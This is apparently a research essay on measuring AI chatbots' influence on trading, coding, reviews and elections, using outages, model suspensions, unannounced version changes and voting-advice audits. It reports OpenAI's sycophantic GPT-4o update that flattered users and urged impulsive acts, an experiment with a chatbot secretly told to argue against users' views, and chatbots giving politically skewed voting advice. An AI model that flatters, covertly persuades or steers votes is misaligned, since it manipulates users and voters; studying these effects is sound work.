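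This is stronger evidence of influence than a fall in trading alone, because trading can fall on a quiet day while its direction still follows ChatGPT's assessment. But short sellers' earlier behaviour shows that people can trade in line with AI sentiment without ChatGPT. The assessment partly reflects what executives said, which investors can also learn from other software or from journalists. Alignment also does not show whether the advice was good. Small investors who moved closer to AI sentiment could have been learning to interpret the calls correctly or repeating the same mistake.

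Cases where models disagree would help separate a model's influence from that of the news. In *When Machines Disagree*, Cheng, Hu and Li (2026; a different Cheng) gave six models the same headlines about US companies. When the cinema chain AMC sold its stake in a Saudi joint venture, OpenAI's and Google's models predicted that the news would hurt its share price the next day, while the other four predicted that it would help. Stocks on which the models disagreed more had lower returns over the rest of the week, but this link was 67% weaker during ChatGPT outages.

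Researchers could select headlines that ChatGPT assesses differently from the other models and test whether small investors' trades follow ChatGPT's assessment. If they do so only while ChatGPT is working, the news alone is unlikely to explain the trades. Researchers could then follow prices for several weeks. A lasting move in the direction of ChatGPT's assessment would suggest that ChatGPT had given investors useful information, while a reversal would suggest that they had overreacted together. Researchers would need ChatGPT's answers from the time of each headline, since a newer version may assess the same news differently.

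If ChatGPT users switch to Claude during a ChatGPT outage, the effect of the outage will understate AI's influence on the market. The outage could still reduce herding, because investors who had all been getting advice from ChatGPT would now get it from different models. Outages that affect several providers at once would help to measure this switching. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026) describes a study by Runjing Lu, Yongxin Xu and Luka Vulicevic that distinguishes severe outages at one provider from outages that affect several of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

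The strongest evidence would come from brokerage accounts matched with records of who consulted ChatGPT, when, and what it answered. Xiaoxue He had neither account data nor prompts. With both, researchers could compare users and non-users trading the same stock in the same minutes, so market turbulence on the comparison days would distort the results much less. If users' trades became less alike during an outage while non-users' trades did not, the loss of ChatGPT would be the likely reason. The size of the change would still depend on how many users had received their advice before the outage.

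## Models withdrawn, updated or changed without notice

When a provider replaces one version of a model with another, people keep asking for advice but get it from a model that tends to recommend different things, whereas a ChatGPT outage leaves them without the chatbot for an hour or two. If their decisions shift towards what the new version tends to recommend, and shift back when the old version returns, the change of version is the likely cause. Researchers need to know when the model changed to make this comparison, and providers do not always disclose it.

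### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. A US export control directive cut off access for every customer from 12 June until 1 July. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used the suspension to test whether programmers finished more work with Fable 5 than with Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model still available. Fable 5 had solved 80% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test, compared with 69.2% for Opus 4.8.

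On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, a developer proposes a change to a project as a "pull request", and someone with permission merges it. By default, Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, adds a line to its work that credits the model as co-author, such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude Opus 4.6". If the pull request's description includes this line, anyone can see which model helped. Hua compared a sample of these descriptions with the credits stored alongside the code, and the model's name matched in 96% to 99% of the cases that could be checked.

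The 297 affected developers had each credited Fable 5 at least once in the three days before the suspension. The comparison group was 8,908 developers who credited Opus 4.8 between late May and mid-July and never credited Fable 5. The main outcome was whether a proposed change was merged within seven days.

Hua used difference-in-differences with two comparisons instead of one. They measure how much better the affected developers did, relative to the comparison group, before the suspension than during it, and after the suspension than during it. Hua's "reversal contrast" is the average of the two. If the affected developers' relative merge rate was 3 points higher before the suspension than during it, and 1 point higher afterwards, the contrast would be 2 points. A lasting change in mid-June, such as a new company policy, would distort only the first comparison. Another event would have to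 affect only Fable 5 users, begin around 12 June and end around 1 July to distort both.

The affected developers credited Fable 5 in 82.3% of their changes before the suspension and 0.9% during it, when most switched to Opus 4.8. But the reversal contrast was only 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3).

Even the 1.4 points may not be due to Fable 5. After access returned, the developers credited it in only 26.9% of their changes, so any effect should have been smaller than in the first three days. Hua's figures instead imply that the gap grew from about 0.7 points before the suspension to about 2.2 points after it, although both estimates are imprecise. The weeks after 1 July also included a US holiday, the release of another Claude model and a temporary limit on subscribers' use of Fable 5.

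### What the merge rate leaves out

The interval makes it unlikely that access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by more than 4.3 points or lowered it by more than 1.4. Developers used Fable 5 for only part of their work, so its effect on the changes made with it could be larger. The share of changes made with Fable 5 was on average 54 points higher when it was available than during the suspension. Dividing the effect of access by 0.54 gives an estimated increase of 2.7 points in the merge rate of changes made with Fable 5, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

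The merge rate had little room to improve, because developers merged over 90% of changes whichever model they used. A merge also shows mainly that the author was satisfied, since few changes had a recorded approval from anyone else. In a sample of 2,019 changes, the author had merged 95%, and 90% had no approval from another account. The typical change was merged within half an hour.

The co-author line also limits what the study can show. Only about 1% of merged changes made with Claude Code name the model in the description, and the share of the affected developers' changes with any Claude credit fell from 16.5% to 6.7% during the suspension. If they stopped crediting Claude on particular kinds of work, the changes Hua could observe before and during the suspension would not be comparable. When Hua included all the developers' changes, with or without a credit, the contrast was 0.5 points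 (−2.3 to +3.3). However, developers credited Fable 5 in so few of these that the estimate would be close to zero even if the model had a sizeable effect.

The result provides almost no evidence about steering, which the study did not set out to measure. A merge records that a developer accepted a change, but not which design the change contained. If Fable 5 had put the same database into every new project and developers had merged all of that code, the merge rate would have been the same.

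### Choices that would reveal steering

To detect steering, a researcher would have to look in the developers' code changes for a signature similar to a chatbot's preference between two similar funds, such as which of two similar libraries a new project uses. The researcher could identify such preferences before examining the code by giving Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the same programming tasks many times.

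Suppose Fable 5 picks library A for 80% of such tasks and Opus 4.8 picks it for 50%. The developers' use of Fable 5 is 54 points higher when it is available, so if they accept whatever the model writes, A's share of their new projects should be about 16 points higher in those periods (0.54 × 30). The gap will be smaller if they often overrule the model. Developers who used Opus 4.8 throughout should show no such shift.

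A reversal contrast should count only new choices. A project that adopted library A on 11 June would probably still be using it on 20 June, whichever model its developers had by then, so a contrast that covered all code in use would miss this kind of steering. The public dataset from Hua's study replaces project names and links with coded identifiers, so a researcher would have to collect the source code again.

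If both models picked A for 80% of tasks, the suspension would not change how often programmers chose A, even if they would have chosen it only half the time without AI. This is a serious limitation in detecting the largest leanings, because models from different companies often share them. For example, the ten models that screened job applicants were all biased against older people.

The petition website Change.org offers users an AI writing tool, which ran on a different language model for a short time in mid-2024. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) reports that the replacement produced different text and that petition length dipped noticeably. Petition text is therefore a suitable outcome for detecting a change of model, which a count of new petitions might not reveal. But much of that text came straight from the tool. The dip is evidence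 that people used the tool, but it doesn't show that the tool changed what anyone campaigned for.

### Testing for effects at each release

Suspensions are rare, but providers release new models every few weeks. Releases are weaker natural experiments because users usually decide when to switch. Hua also studied five upgrades in 2026, following 1,208 developers from the week before each release to the week after. Their merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). The rate fell by 0.7 points among developers who did not switch, so the new models probably did not cause all of the decline. One release also coincided with a fault in Claude Code that affected the old and new versions.

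Comparing different people who use different models is even less reliable. On seven days in July and August, the merge rate was 2.6 percentage points higher for changes that credited Opus 4.8 than for those that credited Fable 5. Among changes by the same developer to the same project, the gap was 0.9 points and not statistically significant. Most of Opus 4.8's apparent advantage therefore seems to have come from who used it and for which projects.

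*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (Hao He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the effects of AI model releases at a single software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged changes per engineer with the help of AI. Changes proposed per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a period in which Anthropic released three major models. A simple before-and-after comparison is weak evidence that the models caused much of this growth, because the same comparison for August 2025, a month without a release, found effects as large as those of the real releases.

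They therefore tested whether developers who used AI gained more after each release than colleagues who did not use AI in the same month.

| Release | First full month | Additional change among AI users |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | +18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | −1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | −22% |
| None (placebo test) | August 2025 | +10% |

None of these figures is statistically significant, and their direction is inconsistent. The company's records did not show which model each developer used, so the release dates show only when developers could have switched. The comparison group had also shrunk so much that, after the release of Opus 4.6, only 36 developers had even one month without recorded AI use. The study therefore can't rule out sizeable effects of the new models, and like Hua's, it counts changes without examining the choices developers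 made in them.

People may also behave differently after an update because the model is new to them. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), an analysis of chat logs, found that users had settled into steady ways of phrasing their requests to GPT-3.5. When they moved to GPT-4, their phrasing began to vary again, about as much as a new user's. If users ask a new model different questions, their decisions may change even if both versions would answer any given question the same way.

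### Online reviews after OpenAI's releases

Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, looked for the effects of new models among people whose AI use nobody recorded. They analysed 2.8 million Trustpilot reviews of 72,298 companies from the seven days before and after each of ten dates in 2023 and 2024 when OpenAI released a model, cut a price, or did both.

Trustpilot labels a review "verified" if it can link the review to a real transaction. The researchers expected fake reviews written with AI to be mostly unverified, so they used verified reviews of the same companies as the comparison group. After the ten dates, the share of one-star ratings rose by 0.34 percentage points more among unverified reviews than among verified ones, and the share of five-star ratings fell by 0.46 points more. These differences came mainly from the four dates with only a new model.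 The researchers found no clear effect for the four dates with only a price cut, or for the two with both.

Lerman and colleagues suggest that firms used the new models to attack competitors. The timing is consistent with this, but they could not observe who wrote any review or whether AI was involved. They expected AI to make each company's reviews more similar to one another, but found no significant change in similarity. Trustpilot removes about 6% of reviews as fake before outsiders can collect them, so a change in its filtering could also have contributed. The researchers consider this less likely because the effect was concentrated among the companies with the fewest and the most reviews.

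Four releases, like the eight ChatGPT outages, are also a small sample, so a single news story that prompts complaints about many companies in the same week could distort the result. On 19 July 2024, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers and disrupted airlines and banks. Stranded customers may well have posted unverified one-star reviews. Those reviews can't explain the whole result, because significant changes also followed the releases in May and September. Repeating the analysis for every ordinary week in the two years would show how often a shift of this size occurs without a release.

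Even if AI wrote the additional one-star reviews, they would be evidence of use rather than steering, because the people who ordered them had presumably already decided to attack a competitor. Steering would mean that honest reviewers gave lower ratings because a model's suggestions leaned that way.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o with a bias that could plausibly have changed important decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please users sycophancy.

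OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding answers that score well on several measures. For this update, it added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main measure, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's checks before the release missed the model's sycophancy. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI also compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users, and those with the new version seemed to like it. Such trials track ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, and a flattering model can be expected to do well on all three. OpenAI relied on these results and went ahead with the release.

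The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's account includes no measurement of how the update changed what users did, and measuring this from outside would be difficult. Fewer than three days passed between the full release and the first correction, and two of them were a weekend, when people make different decisions than on weekdays. The weekend before would be the obvious comparison, but it was Easter. The update reached all ChatGPT users, so there was no country still on the old version to compare against. Many of the decisions would also have come after OpenAI restored the old version. For example, someone whom ChatGPT encouraged on Saturday to leave a job might resign two weeks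 later.

Suppose that 10,000 people asked ChatGPT that weekend whether to quit their jobs, and that flattering answers raised the share who quit within a month from 20% to 25%. In a country where three million people resign each month, the 500 extra resignations would raise the total by less than 0.02%, which nobody would notice. But if researchers could follow those 10,000 people and another 10,000 who had asked the same question on an earlier, ordinary weekend, the five-point gap would be more than eight times its standard error.

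Researchers therefore need records of what individuals did in the weeks after they asked the model, linked to the date they asked and the version that answered. OpenAI's trial before the release would have been a better source than the weekend, because the company's other users served as a holdout. OpenAI could have asked people in both groups a month later what they had decided.

### Changes that users could not see

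OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. Researchers know the update's dates because the company published them after reversing it, but other changes leave no such record.

Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, tested five chatbot configurations twice in a row each day from 13 September to 12 October 2026, using the ordinary chat interfaces and a new temporary chat each time. The chatbots scored the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents from −5 to +5 and the benefits of 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and gave a short reason for each score. Differences between the two tests on the same day showed how much the answers varied by chance.

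Two configurations gave the same action opposite ratings, one positive and one negative, in only about 4% of cases, so switching chatbots would seldom have reversed the judgment. But three of the services changed during the month.

| Chatbot | Dates in 2026 | Change in its judgments | What a user could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Five days from 15 to 21 September | Scores of presidential actions moved towards zero, from an average strength of about 2.8 to 2.0 | Nothing apart from the judgments |
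| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18–21 and 23–24 September | Comments were 16% longer, and reforms seemed less beneficial and less contested | When asked, it said its knowledge ended in August 2026 instead of January |
| Mistral | From 27 September | Average strength fell from 3.2 to 2.5, and confidence from 4.1 to 2.9 | A renamed menu option, and a day later a missing one |

The change at Mistral also cut the average distance between its scores of presidential actions and those of the other chatbots by 40%. Someone comparing Mistral's users with other people at that time might have found growing agreement and wrongly concluded that more people had started using the same model.

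The change in Opus 5 ended on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Vasilyev does not know what caused the change. Anthropic's published history of its instructions to Opus 5 shows no revisions during the test.

One of Hua's five upgrades was from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. Its "before" period was 15 to 21 September, the week when Opus 5 was behaving unusually. The comparison group used Sonnet 5, which also behaved unusually on several of those days. Vasilyev tested political judgments in a chat window and Hua studied programming in Claude Code, so the changes may not have affected Hua's developers, though neither Hua nor the developers could have known whether they did.

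An unannounced change can hide a real effect from a before-and-after comparison. Suppose a chatbot recommends a fund to 50% of the people who ask about it. On 1 September the provider makes an unannounced change that raises the figure to 90%, and on 8 September it announces a new version that also recommends the fund 90% of the time. A researcher who compares the week before the announcement with the week after will find no change in purchases.

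Using the wrong date for a model's change can even produce apparent evidence that the chatbot had no influence. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026), which is about AI's effect on language, proposes a test called version tracking. If a new version uses a word more often, people should later use it more too, especially those with the most exposure to the model. If people consistently change before the model does, the test counts against the model's influence. In the example, purchases would rise a week before the official release, so a researcher who relied on the official date would wrongly conclude that the chatbot had not caused the rise.

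### Keeping a dated record

The remedy is to ask the models the same questions regularly and publish the dated answers. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) did this in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*. From July to November 2024 they asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions, most of them nearly every day. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how far it was from that model's average answer to the same question. A lasting jump in this distance suggests that something about the model has changed.

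The researchers separated questions whose answers might depend on the news, such as who would win, from questions whose answers should not, such as how the election process works. They also included mathematical, medical and general-knowledge questions. A sudden change in answers across all the question types would suggest a general update, while a change only on election questions could reflect new safeguards or, if the model had internet access, the news itself.

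The researchers found clear jumps on three dates. The jump on 2 October appeared only in GPT-4o and coincided with OpenAI's move to a newer version. Those on 3 and 24 September have no known explanation. After 3 September, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to begin its refusals to predict the vote with an apology, although the researchers had requested a specific dated version of the model. Several Claude and GPT models changed that same day, which is odd because competing companies make them. The Perplexity model in the study also switched to a different version that day, so the researchers may have changed their own software. However, Google's Gemini showed no such jump.

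A useful record would log every change to the testing software. Testers should also send their questions to the model directly through its provider. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, got opposite results from GPT-4o in May and June 2026, but had accessed the model through an intermediary, which may have caused the difference.

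Cen's group used the programming interfaces that companies offer to software developers, partly because chatbots limited the number of questions and adapted to earlier conversations. Most people use the chatbots, which can answer differently. Vasilyev's tests came closer to what users see but covered only 55 items. A record for auditors would need answers from both the programming interfaces and the chatbots.

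The tests should use questions that resemble the decisions under study, and must repeat them often enough to detect a change. If a chatbot's rate of recommending a fund rises from 50% to 60%, two answers a day are too few, because the difference between one week and the next would have a standard error of about 19 percentage points. With 200 answers a day, the difference between one day and the next would have a standard error of five points, half the size of the rise. Testing a few hundred important questions this often is affordable. Cen and colleagues spent about $33,500 on their study, plus $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google.

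Both groups have published their data, so a researcher studying American voters in September 2024 or September 2026 can check whether the models changed during that period.

An auditor with a record of a model's answers can start from a date on which they changed, rather than from an announced release. The auditor can then note the direction of the change and predict which purchases or votes should shift and by how much, instead of looking for any change in behaviour. Unannounced changes are particularly useful for this because they attract no publicity, and users who don't know about them have no reason to switch models or ask different questions.

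The record still contains only the answers to an auditor's questions. Chatbots that remember earlier conversations may give their regular users different advice, and only the provider can see what those users were told.

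## Chatbot advice and election results

A dated record of a chatbot's answers shows which way its advice leans, but an auditor still has to find out whether it changed anyone's vote. Shortly before the Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority tested the advice of ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok. It gave them the policy preferences of 1,500 fictitious voters and asked for the three parties that best matched each voter, according to Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025).

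The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens press release *AP warns* (2025) reports that either the far-right PVV or the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA came first in the chatbots' answers in over 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot. Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the split as roughly 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA.

These percentages alone don't prove bias, since half of the profiles might really have been closest to those two parties. The authority therefore compared the chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established websites that match voters with parties. It also found that the chatbots almost never put certain parties first, including the Christian democratic CDA, even when a profile exactly matched the party's views, which is much better evidence that the advice was skewed.

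### Comparing the advice with the result

The centrist party D66 won the election with 16.9% of the vote, narrowly ahead of the PVV, according to International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that monitors elections. The chatbots had put D66 first much less often than the two parties they favoured, both of which won fewer seats than in 2023. The result does not show whether the advice changed votes, because nobody knows how people would have voted without the chatbots.

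Suppose that 16% of voters would have chosen the PVV without chatbots, but a random 5% of voters instead followed a chatbot that recommended the PVV 30% of the time. The party would receive 0.95 × 16% + 0.05 × 30%, or 16.7%. It would receive the same share if nobody followed a chatbot and 16.7% of voters already supported it, so the result alone could not distinguish the two cases. A PVV landslide would have been just as hard to interpret, because the news could have won the party votes and also made chatbots more likely to name it.

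The authority may also have changed what it was measuring, because it published its findings eight days before the vote and warned people not to use chatbots for voting advice. Some voters may then have ignored advice they would otherwise have followed.

### Advice for 6,022 German voters

Studies that use fictitious profiles can show that advice is skewed, but not how it compares with the choices of real people. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, used the answers of 6,022 people surveyed after voting in Germany's 2025 federal election. Respondents placed themselves on scales from 1 to 11 for taxes and social spending, immigration, and climate policy, and rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash only these answers and asked which party each person should vote for.

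They compared its advice with each person's actual vote and with the choice of a simple "expert model", which resembles a conventional voting website. The model scores how well party j matches a voter as

Cⱼ = −Σ wᵢ|xᵢ − zᵢⱼ|

Here xᵢ is the voter's position on issue i, wᵢ is the importance they give it, and zᵢⱼ is the party's position according to a survey of political scientists. A perfect match scores zero, and the model recommends the party with the highest score.

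For example, a voter might stand at 9 on immigration, with an importance of 5, and at 6 on the other two issues, with an importance of 2 each. Party A stands at 10 on immigration and 8 on the others, so it scores −(5 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 2) = −13. Party B stands at 7 on immigration and 6 on the others, so it scores −(5 × 2) = −10, and the model recommends it. If a chatbot placed B at 6 on immigration instead of 7, B's score would fall to −15 and the recommendation would switch to A.

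For just over half of the voters, Gemini recommended a party that, by this measure, matched their views better than the one they had voted for. It recommended the same party to about a third and a worse match to about 12%. The improvement was largest among people with little interest in politics or little formal education. Gemini's recommendation matched the expert model's in 68% of cases.

However, Gemini's errors leaned to the right. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of voters, compared with 19% to 20% for the expert model, and the left-wing Die Linke to under 2%, compared with 5%. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the expert model had matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP. Each of these voters received a plausible suggestion from the right side of politics, so the lean would be hard to notice without adding up the recommendations across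 voters.

Only about 15% of the sample had voted for the AfD. If 5% of voters had followed Gemini instead of voting as they did, and they resembled the rest of the sample, the party's share would have risen by 0.7 points (0.05 × 14). If those voters would otherwise have followed a conventional voting website, the rise would have been about half a point. The half-point figure comes closer to isolating Gemini's own lean, because the 0.7-point figure also includes everything that a calculation based on three issues leaves out, such as the stigma of voting for the AfD.

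Atkinson and Saproza do not know what caused the lean. They suggest that the AfD may appear more often in the training data, or that Gemini may rate the CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts do, which would have the same kind of effect as the one-point change in the example. Gemini received voters' views as numbers, in files of 20 voters each, so someone who describes their views in an ordinary chat might get different advice.

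### How many voters ask

Skewed advice can affect an election only if people seek it. For *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute surveyed 2,499 adults around the time of the 2024 general election. Among chatbot users, 32% said they had used a chatbot to find information directly relevant to their vote, equivalent to 13% of all eligible voters.

American surveys from 2026 give broadly similar figures. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May poll of 1,892 registered voters in which 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. Among undecided voters, who might be the easiest to influence, only 9% said this. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found in March that 56% of adults never used chatbots to learn about politics, and that only 11% would be very comfortable using one to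 help choose a candidate.

The true number of people who get election information from AI may be higher. In the May poll, 62% expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates, and Google often displays an AI-written summary above its results. People who read these summaries may not think of that as consulting a chatbot.

Conversation records seem to show much less interest than surveys do, but they count conversations rather than people. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that 0.51% of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. Someone who has 200 conversations with Claude during a campaign and uses one of them to go through their ballot has consulted it about their vote, even though elections make up only 0.5% of their conversations. That many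 conversations would not be unusual for the roughly one quarter of Americans who use chatbots daily (Pew Research Center, 2026).

People also ask chatbots about politics more as a vote approaches. In Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, the share of conversations about politics rose by about 20% in states that held primaries in May. On midterm election day in November, over 5% of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most users wanted information, but users were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in low-profile contests such as judicial races and ballot measures.

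NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) likewise found voters using chatbots for help with races that had little news coverage. A graphic designer in West Virginia spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, which said it shouldn't tell him how to vote but offered to compare candidates by criteria he chose. A chatbot that recommends no candidate can still influence a voter through the facts it selects, and counting explicit recommendations would miss this influence.

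### How far the answers move people

Experiments have shown that chatbots can change political views. Two of the best-known studies appeared in 2025, by Hause Lin and colleagues in *Nature* and by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues in *Science*. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) point out in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that in nearly all such studies, researchers pay people to discuss a chosen topic with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. Participants then state their opinions or voting intentions in a survey, which has no consequences for them and may not match what they do at the polls.

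A shared model can favour one side without being told to persuade anyone, and two experiments come closer to this situation. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), participants discussed the US presidential race with models that had no instructions to persuade. Biden supporters and neutral voters leaned further towards Biden when the models' answers were more favourable to him, and Trump supporters became less supportive of Trump. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul and Ibrahim (2025) randomly assigned voters to discuss a policy issue with a model and found that they moved towards the model's position by 3.5 percentage points on average. Both studies measured views rather than votes, in conversations the researchers had arranged.

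Velez and colleagues tested what happens when people mostly choose the topics themselves. They built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The rest used an ordinary version, and at the end 632 of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

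The researchers then treated a question about a payment of $1,500 a month as if it were a ballot measure.

| Type of persuasion | Change in attitudes | Change in hypothetical vote | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert arguments | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 point | −1.6 to 3.7 points |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

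The covert version raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to encourage it. The researchers estimated that even users who did receive the arguments changed their views by only about 0.07 standard deviations. The relevant sentences typically totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users of the covert version also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

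Voters who ask for advice fall somewhere between these two cases. They raise the subject themselves, but the chatbot usually has no instructions to change their minds. The effect on their votes could plausibly lie anywhere between the two results, and the experiments don't narrow that range much further.

Chatbots sometimes change voters' minds with information the voters would have found anyway. In randomised trials with 2,858 people in the UK, the AI Security Institute found that researching a political issue with a chatbot increased knowledge about as much as using a search engine. If a voter switches parties after learning something that a search would have turned up, the switch is not part of the chatbot's influence.

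### From advice to votes

Combining the figures on use and influence gives a rough estimate. Suppose 13% of voters ask a chatbot about the election, and a net 4% of them switch to the same party (for example, 7% move towards it and 3% move away). The party's share of the vote then rises by 0.13 × 0.04, or about 0.5 percentage points. The 13% comes from a survey of people seeking information, not necessarily advice, and the 4% is only an illustration.

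An effect of this size could decide a close election. About 10.6 million people voted in the Netherlands in 2025, so 0.5 points would be roughly 55,000 votes, more than the gap between D66 and the PVV. If the votes came from the party's main rival, the gap between the two would change by twice that number.

Opinion polls are too imprecise to detect an effect of about 0.5 points. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a typical US survey of 1,036 adults, has a margin of error of 4.1 points, about eight times the size of the effect. Reducing the margin to 0.5 points with the same methods would take about 70,000 respondents. The margin also covers only chance variation in who is sampled, not errors that arise because some groups refuse to answer or because people change their minds before voting.

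### Comparing areas

Researchers could instead check whether a party gained more votes where more people used chatbots. For each area a, they would fit the line

swingₐ = α + β × useₐ + errorₐ

where the swing is the change in the party's share since the last election, use is the percentage of voters who consulted a chatbot, and β is the net share of those people who switched. In the example, β is 0.04.

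Suppose that use varies between areas with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and that swings for unrelated reasons, such as a popular local candidate, also have a standard deviation of 3 points. An area with 16% use would then swing only 0.12 points more than one with 13%, a difference that is easy to lose among unrelated swings of several points. With n areas, the standard error of β is

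3/(3 × √n) = 1/√n

For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error. (The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the usual threshold for significance, and 0.84, which provides the 80% chance.) Researchers would therefore need

n = (2.8/0.04)² = 4,900 areas

With the UK's 650 parliamentary constituencies, the test would reliably detect only an effect of about 11%, almost three times as large. The inputs are again illustrative, and the answer is sensitive to them. If unrelated swings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about 1,200 areas would be enough.

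The calculation also assumes that researchers know how many people in each area used chatbots. The UK survey of 2,499 adults would provide fewer than four people per constituency, and errors in measuring use would make the estimated effect too small on average.

A bigger problem is that areas with heavy chatbot use differ from others in ways that affect voting. In a Dutch survey reported by the University of Amsterdam (2025), 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 were likely to use AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over. Suppose that 20% of young voters and 10% of others use chatbots, and that young voters swing towards a party by 4 points more than others because they like its housing policy. An area where the share of young voters is ten points higher would have one point more chatbot use and swing 0.4 points further towards the party. The test would estimate that chatbots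 had caused 40% of their users to switch, ten times the effect in the example, even if they had influenced nobody.

Adding more areas would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it. Researchers can adjust for age, which is in official statistics, but it is harder to adjust for chatbot users' interest in technology or the news they follow.

Comparing several contests on the same ballot would remove some of these differences. Suppose a chatbot tends to favour one ballot measure and oppose another. If it influences voters, areas where it is heavily used should support the first measure more, and the second less, than other areas do. A general difference between young and old areas would not produce this pattern unless young voters shared the chatbot's preferences. The influence would be easiest to detect on low-profile measures, because people ask for more help with them and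 have fewer other sources of information.

### Following individual voters

A panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly, could provide better evidence if participants agreed to share their chat records. Researchers could record how each person planned to vote, what advice the chatbot gave, and how the person said they had voted. They could then check whether people moved towards the party that the chatbot's answers had favoured in their own conversation. Testing the chatbots repeatedly throughout the campaign, as Cen's group did in 2024, would show whether their advice had changed.

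The order of events matters because politics also changes what people say to chatbots. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares conversations just before and after news organisations declared the winner of a US presidential election. The result made people more likely to discuss politics, even outside the United States, and conversations showed more hostility between political camps. A match between chat records and people's political views might therefore reflect the election's effect on the chats. Even when the chat comes first, someone already drifting towards a party may ask questions that lead the chatbot to favour it.

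Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly choosing who receives the advice. With two equal groups and a close two-way race, the standard error of the difference in vote share between the groups is about √(0.5/n), where n is the size of each group. Detecting a four-point effect with 80% power takes 2,450 people per group, or 4,900 in total, which is much more practical than 4,900 areas. Asking everyone beforehand how they intend to vote would reduce the number needed, since most people vote as they had planned.

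This assumes that everyone in one group consults the chatbot about the election and nobody in the other does. But researchers can't stop people from using ChatGPT at home. If an invitation to try the chatbot raised the share who consulted it from 13% to 63%, the difference between the groups would be half as large, and the study would need four times as many people, about 19,600.

Researchers would also have to decide what to offer the comparison group. If its members received nothing, the study would measure the effect of getting any help. If they used a conventional voting website, the study would come closer to measuring the chatbot's own lean, as the expert model did in Germany. Giving people skewed advice before a real election would be hard to justify, but researchers could test chatbots that people already use. A four-point effect among 2,450 people would change about 98 votes, which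 could matter in a small local race but rarely in a national one.

Because ballots are secret, even this design would rely on what people say about their votes. But American voter records show who voted in each election, so researchers could check directly whether a chatbot's advice made people more or less likely to vote.

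## What providers can measure and outsiders cannot

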